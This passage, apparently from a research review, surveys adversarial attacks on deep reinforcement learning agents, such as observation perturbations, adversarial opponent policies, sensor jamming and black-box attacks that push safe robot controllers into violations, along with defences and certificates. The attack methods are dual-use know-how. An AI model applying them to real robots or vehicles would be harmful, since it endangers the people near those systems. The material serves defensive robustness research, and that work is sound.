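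They then retrained DQN agents in this way themselves, attacking half the frames, and tested them with ten steps of PGD at an epsilon of 1/255, or one brightness level. Under attack, the retrained agents lost every point in Pong and scored nothing in Freeway, like ordinary agents. Without an attack, they scored 10 instead of 21 in Pong and 25 instead of 34 in Freeway.

One reason for the failure is that FGSM is a weak attack, so an agent can learn to resist its perturbations and remain vulnerable to others within the same size limit. Zhang and colleagues (2021) add that the main weakness of Atari agents probably lies in how the network processes its input. Training on a sample of attacked frames corrects the network only for inputs close to those frames, and they argue that limiting how sharply its outputs can change works better.

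Retraining did no better on the MuJoCo tasks. In 2020, PPO agents that faced a critic-based attack on half their training steps barely learned to move, scoring 174 on Hopper compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. In the 2021 tests, the same approach produced competent agents, so the earlier collapse was probably due in part to the implementation. But training against this weak attack left the agents worse off than ordinary PPO agents under the strongest attack. They scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 636 and 1,086 for the ordinary agents.

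### Penalising changes of action

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for how far an attacker could move the agent's action. They based the penalty on their bound linking lost return to changes in the action distribution. In SA-PPO, their version for PPO agents, they measure this distance with the same formula as the maximal action difference (MAD) attack and add up its largest possible values over the visited states. A weight $\kappa$ sets how much the penalty counts against reward.

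The largest possible value is hard to compute, so the two versions of the method approximate it in different ways. One searches for the worst false observation with noisy gradient steps, but it can miss the worst case, which makes the penalty too small. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear part of the network with simple upper and lower limits, to compute an upper bound on the change. The bound may be too high, but no allowed perturbation can cause a larger change.

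SA-DQN applies the same idea to discrete actions. Let $a^*$ be the agent's preferred action in the true state. The penalty for that state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Suppose the constant $c$ is 0.5, and the worst allowed perturbation leaves the preferred action ahead of the next-best action by only 0.1. The penalty is then −0.1, and training can still lower it by widening the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.5 under every allowed perturbation, the penalty stays at −0.5 and has no further effect.

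The table gives average scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack with an epsilon of 1/255. The imitation method, which trains a network with provable limits on its outputs to copy a DQN, was tested against a weaker four-step attack.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Retrained on attacked frames | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
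| Imitation | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

These gains are large, given that the budget is about 20 times the one PA-AD used to make an ordinary DQN lose every point of Pong. Running PGD for 50 steps did not lower the scores of the agents trained with convex relaxation any further. In Road Runner, the relaxation agent scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, while the gradient-search agent's score fell from 34,032 to 20,402 under attack.

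The penalty gave less protection on the MuJoCo tasks. SA-PPO minimizes the quantity that MAD maximizes, so MAD did little damage. On Walker2d, with a budget of 0.05, an agent trained with convex relaxation scored 4,487 without an attack and 4,343 under MAD. Under robust Sarsa, which uses value estimates to find harmful actions, it scored 2,168. On Hopper, with a budget of 0.075, the corresponding scores were 3,704, 3,443 and 1,236. The penalty reduces how much an attacker can change the agent's action but does not account for which changes are dangerous, so robust Sarsa can use the remaining influence to cause dangerous changes.

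The best result was on Humanoid, where each observation has 376 numbers. An SA-PPO agent trained with gradient search scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 5,271 and 884 for an ordinary agent. On InvertedPendulum, a DDPG version trained with convex relaxation kept its perfect score of 1,000 under every attack, while the version trained with gradient search fell to 423 and an ordinary agent to 92.

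### Training against a learned attacker

Even an agent with a perfect picture of its situation can have a fragile plan, such as a route along the edge of a trap. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues argued that smoothing the network's outputs doesn't directly fix this. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the agent and an SA-RL attacker together:

1. Freeze the attacker, let the agent play on altered observations, and update the agent to collect more reward.
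2. Freeze the agent, let the attacker alter its observations, and update the attacker to reduce that reward.
3. Repeat until training ends.

They also gave some agents an LSTM, a network with memory. In their small grid with traps, a planning program with memory almost completely cancelled the effect of the attacker that had defeated the agent without memory.

The next table gives the return without an attack and under the strongest of six attacks, one of which is SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with the median robustness.

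| Task | Budget | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
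| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

ATLA without memory did worse than SA-PPO on all four tasks. Memory helped only when combined with ATLA training. An LSTM agent trained in the ordinary way fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, depended most on the SA-PPO penalty. This fits the idea that a large observation gives the attacker more ways to exploit the network itself. On Hopper, strengthening the penalty did not bring SA-PPO up to the level of the ATLA agents, and the largest penalty weight reduced the return without an attack to 1,436.

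Sun, Zheng and colleagues later used PA-AD as the attacker in the same alternating loop, because an agent learns little from an attacker that can't find its weaknesses. They called the result PA-ATLA and reported better robustness than earlier methods on several tasks. Any such method must train two networks at once, which Venkatesh and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and sometimes unstable.

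### Bounded outputs and stronger attacks

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains agents using bounds on the network's outputs. It computes these bounds with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single number. For example, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, twice the input minus 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each output, and RADIAL penalizes the agent when those ranges allow harmful behavior.

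*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, compares RADIAL with SA-PPO and two newer methods. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method with the official code and reported median results. The SA-PPO agents show how much the verdict depends on the attack:

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
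| Hopper | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
| Walker2d | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 | 3,759 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| Ant | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |

The budgets are the same as in the ATLA table. Tested only with the attacks from 2020, the Walker2d agent would appear to keep 57 percent of its return, but under PA-AD it keeps 20 percent. On Ant, the share falls from 82 to 44 percent.

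The returns also vary between separately trained agents. Sun, Zheng and colleagues had reduced another SA-PPO agent to a return of −1,296 on Ant with the same budget. The 2025 study may have used a more robust agent or weaker PA-AD attackers. Comparisons between attacks are therefore more reliable within one study than across studies.

The next table gives the return without an attack and under the strongest of the six attacks in the 2025 study. WocaR estimates the agent's worst-case return during training and penalizes changes of action. Li and colleagues propose the BAR-PPO method.

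| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,254 → 993 | 3,629 → 1,171 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 4,875 → 997 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 4,358 → 2,364 | 4,069 → 1,830 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

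PA-AD was the strongest attack on eight of the 16 defended agents, SA-RL on five and robust Sarsa on three. Random noise, the critic attack and MAD were never the strongest, so a test that uses only those three is weak evidence that a defended agent is robust. A test with PA-AD alone would have missed the worst result on the other eight agents.

RADIAL's results call for some caution because its Walker2d agent earned little more than half the return of an ordinary agent even without an attack. This suggests that the method was hard to tune for that task or that the retraining went badly. Researchers also usually know the settings of their own method better than those of its rivals, which may favor BAR-PPO.

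### The trade-off between return and robustness

Agents trained to resist attack often get a lower return when no attacker is present. In the 2021 tests, SA-PPO cut the clean return on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632. But the same method raised the clean return on Humanoid, and the penalty on sudden changes raised a DDPG agent's clean return on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540. Such a penalty may help an agent learn a task that it would otherwise learn badly.

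Training directly against the strongest adversary lowered the clean return of Li and colleagues' agents on the other tasks too, though on HalfCheetah the agent lost most of it. The reduction was 32 percent on Hopper, 56 percent on Walker2d and 68 percent on Ant. The training also raised the worst return in every case, on Ant from −3,107 to 1,648. The share of its return that an agent keeps under attack is a poor measure by itself, because an agent can keep most of a low return. The Ant agent lost only about 3 percent under attack, but its return without an attack was only 1,709.

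Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary makes good policies hard to reach. Suppose a robot can either shuffle slowly and safely or run in a way that withstands attack. The policies between these two run but fall when attacked. Against the strongest adversary, they score worse than shuffling, so an algorithm that improves the agent in small steps never gets past them. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a low value.

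BAR-PPO trains the agent against the perturbation that most changes its action distribution, and mixes in some ordinary training. Even without the ordinary training, using this gentler adversary instead of the strongest one raised clean returns by 75 to 156 percent and worst-case returns by 4 to 209 percent. These results suggest that an attacker can be too strong for an agent to learn from, whereas ATLA is based on the idea that agents need a strong one.

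In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed adjusting the attacker's strength from one state to the next. Their reward-preserving attack must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. If an agent could expect 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest allowed attack, then with $\alpha=0.6$ it must still be able to expect

$$20+0.6\times(100-20)=68.$$

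A critic estimates the return for 40 perturbation sizes, and the method finds the largest that satisfies this condition. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly from below that limit. For example, the perturbation would be small on a narrow bridge but could be large in open terrain.

They tested the method on HalfCheetah, continuing the training of a SAC agent with three random seeds. The condition normally limited perturbations to an $\ell_2$ size of 0.3 but occasionally allowed up to 0.5. After 30 million steps, agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a range of perturbation budgets, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size resisted mainly that size. Agents trained with random sizes were more versatile, but still earned less reward than the $\alpha=0.6$ agent, with or without an attack.

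The main comparison used the same one-step critic attack for training and testing. Schott and colleagues report similar tendencies with other attack methods. But given how far SA-PPO's scores fell under PA-AD, testing against a full set of trained attackers, ideally on more than one robot, would be much more convincing.

### Defences applied after training

A defender can also process observations before they reach the network, without changing the network itself. *RoAd-RL*, the benchmark library from June 2026, includes seven such defences. Mohan and colleagues added them to their LunarLander and highway tests, running 600 episodes for each of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The table shows average returns over the same range of budgets as before, as a fraction of the return without an attack or defence.

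| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | 4-bit rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces any observation it finds suspicious with an earlier one, so a false alarm makes the lander act on old information. Rounding to four bits leaves only 16 levels, which may be tolerable for an image but is coarse for a lander's speed or angle.

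The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that temporal smoothing performs consistently well. Averaging the last three observations helped the SAC agent in LunarLander but nearly halved the return of the SAC agent on the highway, which the attacks had not harmed. When a quantity changes steadily, the average of its last three values equals its value one step ago, and this delay may hurt a driving agent that depends on exact distances.

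These tests also favour the defender because the library computes each perturbation on the undefended policy and applies the defence afterward. An attacker who knew about the moving average could plan a perturbation that lasts three steps. The benchmark doesn't yet include adversarial training or certificates.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Another defence changes how the agent chooses its action. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, a method by Sun and Zheng, keeps a set $M$ of all the true states that fit what the agent has seen and done so far. On receiving observation $\tilde s$, the agent picks

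$$\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\in M\cap B(\tilde s)} Q(m,a).$$

Suppose the true state could be any of three. Moving right is worth 5, 4 or −10, depending on the state, and moving up is worth 2, 2 or 1. The agent moves up because the worst case for moving up is 1, compared with −10 for moving right.

The original method uses this pessimism both to learn the Q-values and to choose actions after training. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two uses on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent loses a point for each step, gains 10 at a gold square and loses 10 at a bomb. The attacker can misreport the agent's position by one square. They repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds and trained 21 attackers.

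| How the agent learned | How it acts | No attack | Attackers trained for that rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest Q-value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic values | Best worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic values | Highest Q-value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Ordinary values, attacked data | Best worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Ordinary values, attacked data | Highest Q-value | 7 | −564 | −950 |

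Most of the protection came from how the agent chooses its actions. Switching to the worst-case rule improved the worst return on 90 percent of seeds with the pessimistic values and on 76 percent with the ordinary values. Training on attacked observations without that rule helped very little, much as with the Atari agents of 2017.

The pessimistic agent performed badly without an attacker. It reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70 percent of episodes, usually because it would not pass near the bomb, and on more than half the seeds it did worse with no attack than under any attack tested. A one-square error is very large on such a small map. On a continuous version of the grid, where the relative error was smaller, the worst-case rule lowered the clean return only from 4.1 to 3.7. An attacker that searched for harmful observations reduced an ordinary agent's return to −20.8 and the pessimistic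 agent's only to 2.0.

Two further results from this study matter for testing any defence, because they show that an agent's measured robustness depends on what the attacker can see and which attack it uses. Attackers that could see only the true position reduced the pessimistic agent's return on the small grid to −159, but those that could also see the agent's set $M$ reduced it to −435. On the continuous grid, the ordinary agent's return under ten steps of PGD was 4.1, which made it look perfectly robust, although the search attack could reduce its return severely. PGD changed the preferred action in only 28 percent of the states that the agent visited.

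The same defence gave less conclusive results on CartPole, with an epsilon of 0.05. Under random search for harmful observations, its average return was 459, compared with 300 for an ordinary agent, but it did worse than the ordinary agent on one of the five seeds. Against four of the five pessimistic agents, a trained attacker never ended an episode during its training. Venkatesh and colleagues did not count this as evidence of robustness. The defence also used the true equations of motion, which a real agent would have to learn, to update the set of possible states.

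### What a certificate guarantees

All of these scores depend on which attacks the testers used. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation in a stated set, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

The simplest kind of certificate covers one action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used convex relaxation to bound a DQN's Q-values over all allowed perturbations of a frame. If the lower bound for "up" is 4.1 and the upper bounds for all other actions are below 3.9, no allowed perturbation can stop the agent from choosing "up".

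With an epsilon of 1/255, the best SA-DQN agents had certificates for every action in the tested episodes of Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent of actions in Bank Heist and 47.5 percent in Road Runner. For Pong and Freeway, this guarantees the score in those episodes, because the game plays out the same way if the attacker can't change any action.

A certification rate of 98.4 percent gives no comparable guarantee, because about 16 actions in an episode of 1,000 would lack a certificate. An attack that changed one of them could take the game into situations that the test never reached, where the rate might be much lower. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify the return itself for most reinforcement learning tasks.

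A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. The gradient-search SA-DQN agent won every point of Pong under PGD but had no certified actions. A certificate can be missing because the computed limits on the network's outputs are far too wide. Suppose two units in a network always have the same value, between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval bounds treat them as independent and allow any difference from −1 to 1.

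Certificates can also guide the agent's decisions. CARRL, by Lütjens, Everett and How, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value across inputs near the observation and picks the action with the highest bound. This protects against errors in the observation only to the extent that the Q-values are correct.

To certify the return, researchers add random noise to the agent's observations. An attacker can then shift the distribution of what the agent sees only slightly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the total shift has an $\ell_2$ size of at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most

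$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent whose returns lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most this much expected return. With $\sigma=0.05$, the limit is 0.08 for a budget of 0.01, 0.38 for a budget of 0.05, and 0.95 for a budget of 0.2, at which point the guarantee is nearly worthless. More noise gives a better guarantee but makes the agent's observations less useful.

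In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extended this approach to agents that also care about variation in their returns. They replaced the average of the return $X$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X],$$

where a negative $\beta$ means aversion to risk. With $\beta=-0.4$, an average of 10 and a variance of 4, the value is about 9.2. Their algorithm estimates a lower limit on this value from simulated episodes and holds with 99 percent confidence.

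They computed limits for LunarLander, CartPole and a machine maintenance problem, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 and with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, up to 1 in LunarLander. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values than ordinary agents, especially at larger budgets. In LunarLander, the limits improved as the training $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, but worsened at −0.8.

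The maintenance problem suggests why. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold, so a badly worn machine is further above it and a false reading is less likely to prevent the repair. An agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

These certificates are hard to compare with the MuJoCo tests because their budget covers the whole episode, while the MuJoCo attackers could use their full budget at every step. An attacker who spreads a total $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 evenly over 1,000 steps can shift each observation by only 0.0016.

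The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this on the grounds that an early change affects everything that follows. Kumar and colleagues' 2021 work on policy smoothing gives stronger support, since it shows that any attack with a shared $\ell_2$ budget can be reduced to one that uses the whole budget at the start. That result doesn't cover an attacker who gets a new budget at each step. The certificate applies only to the agent with noise added, so a designer who removes the noise to improve performance loses the guarantee.

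### Changes outside the certified set

Many ordinary changes to an image lie far outside the sets that these methods cover. If the camera shifts by one pixel, a point at the edge of a white object can turn from white to black, which is 255 times the change that an epsilon of 1/255 allows. Making the whole picture ten brightness levels lighter is ten times the limit, though a person could play just as well.

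In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested Atari agents on changes to the game images, including shifts, rotations, blurring, compression, and different brightness and contrast. These changes required no access to the agent's network but could severely reduce its score. Agents trained with certified defences remained sensitive to them and were in some cases less robust than ordinary agents.

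This doesn't contradict the certificates, which don't cover rotated or brighter images, but it undermines the common practice of calling an agent "robust" based on tests with one norm. It also suggests that training an agent to ignore small pixel changes may make it depend more on features that larger, natural changes disturb, although the experiments don't establish this.

The usual reply is to state the defence's scope more narrowly, as Venkatesh and colleagues do. This fairly answers the charge that the guarantee is false, but it doesn't help someone whose camera may slip out of position.

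A more ambitious response is to enlarge the allowed set $B(s)$, for example to include every view from a camera that has turned by up to two degrees. The designer would then need usefully tight bounds on the agent's outputs over that set. The set would also have to exclude changes that hide information the agent needs, such as moving the ball out of the picture, because training cannot restore that information.

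## Tests on robots, world models and agents with opponents

Most of the attacks so far assume that the attacker can directly change the numbers entering the victim's network, which a rival player or another driver can't do. Fewer experiments study attackers with less control. Some of these involve opponents, disrupted sensors or a few real robots.

### What the attacker is assumed to control

Experiments usually place the attacker between the sensor and the network. FGSM on an Atari agent needs more access, because the attacker also has to rewrite the three frames already in memory. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* argues that an attacker with this access doesn't need adversarial perturbations, since it could overwrite the agent's memory. The argument also applies, less strongly, to an attacker who can alter only the incoming video. That attacker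 could blank the screen or replay old frames, so keeping the perturbation small helps the attacker only if a person or a detector is checking the input.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In the same study, Pong ran at 60 frames a second, which left the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent, but an attack that averaged gradients over the opening frames of each episode took 5.3 seconds. The researchers instead recorded one episode and spent about two minutes computing a single pattern. Adding that pattern to each incoming frame took 0.027 milliseconds. With an epsilon of 0.01, this lowered the agent's score from 21 to −19.8 without rewriting any stored frames. But the attacker still needed the victim's weights and write access to the video, and the epsilon was ten times the one that often halved returns in 2017.

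In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can alter what an agent observes. In an online game, an outsider would have to break into the game's server to do this, which they say typically takes professional hackers tens of thousands of hours. They give no evidence for this figure, and a dishonest employee would need much less time. Still, anyone can join an online game as a player, so it makes sense to ask how much damage a player can do.

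### Opponents that win by their movements

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied this kind of attacker in four two-player games between robots simulated in MuJoCo: a penalty shootout, a race in which a blocker tries to stop a runner, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged "ants".

The attacker controls one player and trains it with PPO against a frozen victim, rewarding it only for winning. The attacker can observe the victim's actions but not its weights. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker trained its player for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

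In the race, the attacking blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Blocker | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
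| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner's view of its opponent was masked, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar observations alone aren't enough to defeat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of races.

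The attack worked less well in humanoid sumo, where a player loses as soon as it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games, a smaller share than the best ordinary opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues also found that the attacker won much less often in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. They attribute this to observation size, because the attacker's joints supply 15 of the victim's inputs in the ant game and 24 in the humanoid game. The result is consistent with the idea that more inputs give an attacker more influence, but it is weak evidence for it. In the linear model from the first section, going from 15 to 24 inputs raises the advantage over random noise by only about 26 percent. The four-legged ant is also harder to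 knock over than the humanoid, which alone could explain the result.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but the protection was only partial. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker that won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. A runner retrained only against the attacker also lost the ability to beat an ordinary blocker.

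Wu and colleagues built a stronger version of the earlier attack. Their attacker trains an approximation of the victim's policy and estimates when the victim's actions depend most on its opponent. It gets extra reward for changing the victim's actions at those moments. The attacker won 60 percent of MuJoCo games on average, compared with 50 percent for the earlier attack, and 100 percent of simulated Pong games, compared with 90 percent. These tests also used only simulation.

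The main practical obstacle is that the attacker has to train against the victim. At 50 decisions a second, 20 million steps would take more than four days of continuous play against the real agent. An attacker with a copy of the victim can run those games in simulation, but making the copy may require the kind of access this attack was meant to avoid.

### Timed noise against navigation agents

Attackers can also disrupt a sensor from outside. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which pulsed signals disrupted the sensors of a Tesla Model S. They simulated disturbances by setting the whole observation to zero, blurring it with a Gaussian filter, or adding an FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 0.3.

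The navigation agent had to collect yellow bananas and avoid blue ones. It observed 37 numbers, which gave its velocity and the objects detected along rays in front of it. In the other two tasks, a robot arm reached for a target and a small self-driving car drove using camera images. All three ran in simulators, although the car is modeled on a real radio-controlled one.

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing when to attack. The first chose up to 40 random moments per episode. The second used the rule of Lin and colleagues, which attacks when the agent strongly prefers one action. The third was a weighted version of that rule, which keeps a running weight for each action and updates it from the agent's Q-values. The fourth was a black-box attacker trained to lower the agent's reward without access to its network weights. The table gives the average rewards of the DQN agents.

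| Task | No attack | Random moments | Lin and colleagues' rule | Weighted rule | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Banana collector | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Self-driving car | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Random timing did much less harm than the other methods, which suggests that the choice of when to attack matters outside Atari too. But the random attacks were limited to 40 per episode, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many attacks the other methods made, so some of the gap could come from the other methods attacking more often.

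Each reward is also an average over all three kinds of disturbance, so the results don't show how much damage the outages did by themselves. That number matters most for a realistic attack, because an outsider with a jammer could plausibly cause an outage but would find it much harder to add a precise FGSM pattern.

### Agents with a learned world model

*ARB4WM* also assumes full access but tests a different kind of agent, Dreamer. A Dreamer agent compresses each camera image into an internal state and learns to predict how that state will change. During training, it practices in episodes imagined from these predictions. When it acts, an actor network chooses the action from the current internal state, which also carries information from earlier frames.

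The benchmark covers four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated tasks, half from Meta-World and half from the DeepMind Control Suite. Its attacker has the agent's weights and computes perturbations with five objectives, using both one-step and ten-step methods. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, which had the highest average score on both sets of tasks. Scores are averaged over perturbation budgets, and 1 is the maximum performance. The last column counts the agent-task combinations, across all four agents, on which each objective did the most damage.

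| Objective of the perturbation | Meta-World | Control Suite | Strongest (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Make the action more random | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 |
| Change the action distribution (as in MAD) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Move the internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Make the image contradict the prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 |

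The counts make the differences look larger than they are. On the Control Suite, R2-Dreamer scored 0.350 when the attacker targeted the critic and 0.351 when it targeted the action distribution. Both are far below the 0.82 under random noise, so the choice between these objectives matters much less than using either one instead of random noise.

The paper's table shows which objective is best at finding harmful images. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion about which components are vulnerable, because a Dreamer agent's critic helps to train the actor but plays no part in choosing actions afterward. A perturbation that lowers the value estimate can therefore do harm only by changing the internal state that the actor also uses. Replacing one component's output during an attack with its output on the clean image would test more directly which component fails.

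On four Control Suite tasks, with budgets of up to 0.12, the attack on the critic reduced R2-Dreamer's score to 0.44 when it altered every frame, 0.68 when it altered every second frame and 0.89 when it altered every fourth. Attacking only the first half of an episode gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.74 for the second half. The paper attributes the lower score from first-half attacks to errors that stay in the agent's memory, but a robot that falls over early also stays in a bad physical position. Telling these explanations apart would require resetting the memory halfway through the episode.

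### Attacks built from recorded demonstrations

Safe reinforcement learning trains robot controllers to maximize reward while keeping expected safety violations below a limit. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* uses only 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior from such a controller. It doesn't need the controller's weights or train against it.

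The attacker builds three models. A dynamics model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A surrogate policy learns the task in the attacker's own copy of the environment. A constraint model $\hat c$ learns to give low scores to observations from the recordings and high scores to those that the surrogate produces. During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

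$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\hat c\big(f(o_t,\pi(o_t+\delta))\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the surrogate and $f$ is the dynamics model. In words, it looks for a false observation that would make the surrogate take an action leading somewhere a safe controller rarely goes. It then shows that observation to the victim.

The main tests used four simulated car and drone tasks and one simulated road. They measured safety by roughly the number of steps on which the controller broke a rule, such as a speed limit. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 on the road.

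| Task | Largest budget | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.2 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 0.2 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.2 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive (road) | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smallest. In seven of the 12, the attack also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics.

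Return was a poor indicator of these attacks. On the simulated road, it fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest attack budget, while the controller went from almost never speeding to speeding on about 12 steps per episode. On DroneRun, return under attack rose as the budget and the number of violations grew, probably because a drone that breaks the speed limit covers more ground.

The safety results for defended agents resemble those for return. At a budget of 0.1, the best version of training that penalizes changes of action, as SA-PPO does, reduced the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. The same version lowered the clean return on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553. Training against attacks gave only modest protection on CarCircle and raised the cost on DroneRun from 66 to between 108 and 259. Each defense had only one trained agent per task, so individual numbers could easily change in a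 repeat.

### Tests on physical robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose walking controller was trained by reinforcement learning. The robot had performed well in a competition held underground. Their attacker, a second policy trained in simulation, altered the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees and gave it adversarial but permitted walking commands. The attack made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground. An attack limited to 2 degrees failed both in simulation and on the robot.

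A 3-degree orientation error is realistic, since the robot's estimates were sometimes off by almost that much while it walked indoors. However, natural errors aren't chosen to make the robot fall, and the attack also needed control of the commands. In simulation, altering the commands, the orientation or the forces on the feet alone never toppled the robot, but altering any two together did.

Random tests were very bad at finding such weaknesses. On a simpler walking controller in simulation, four standard push tests, run 1,000 times each, caused no falls, while a trained attacker with the same force limit toppled the robot every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded.

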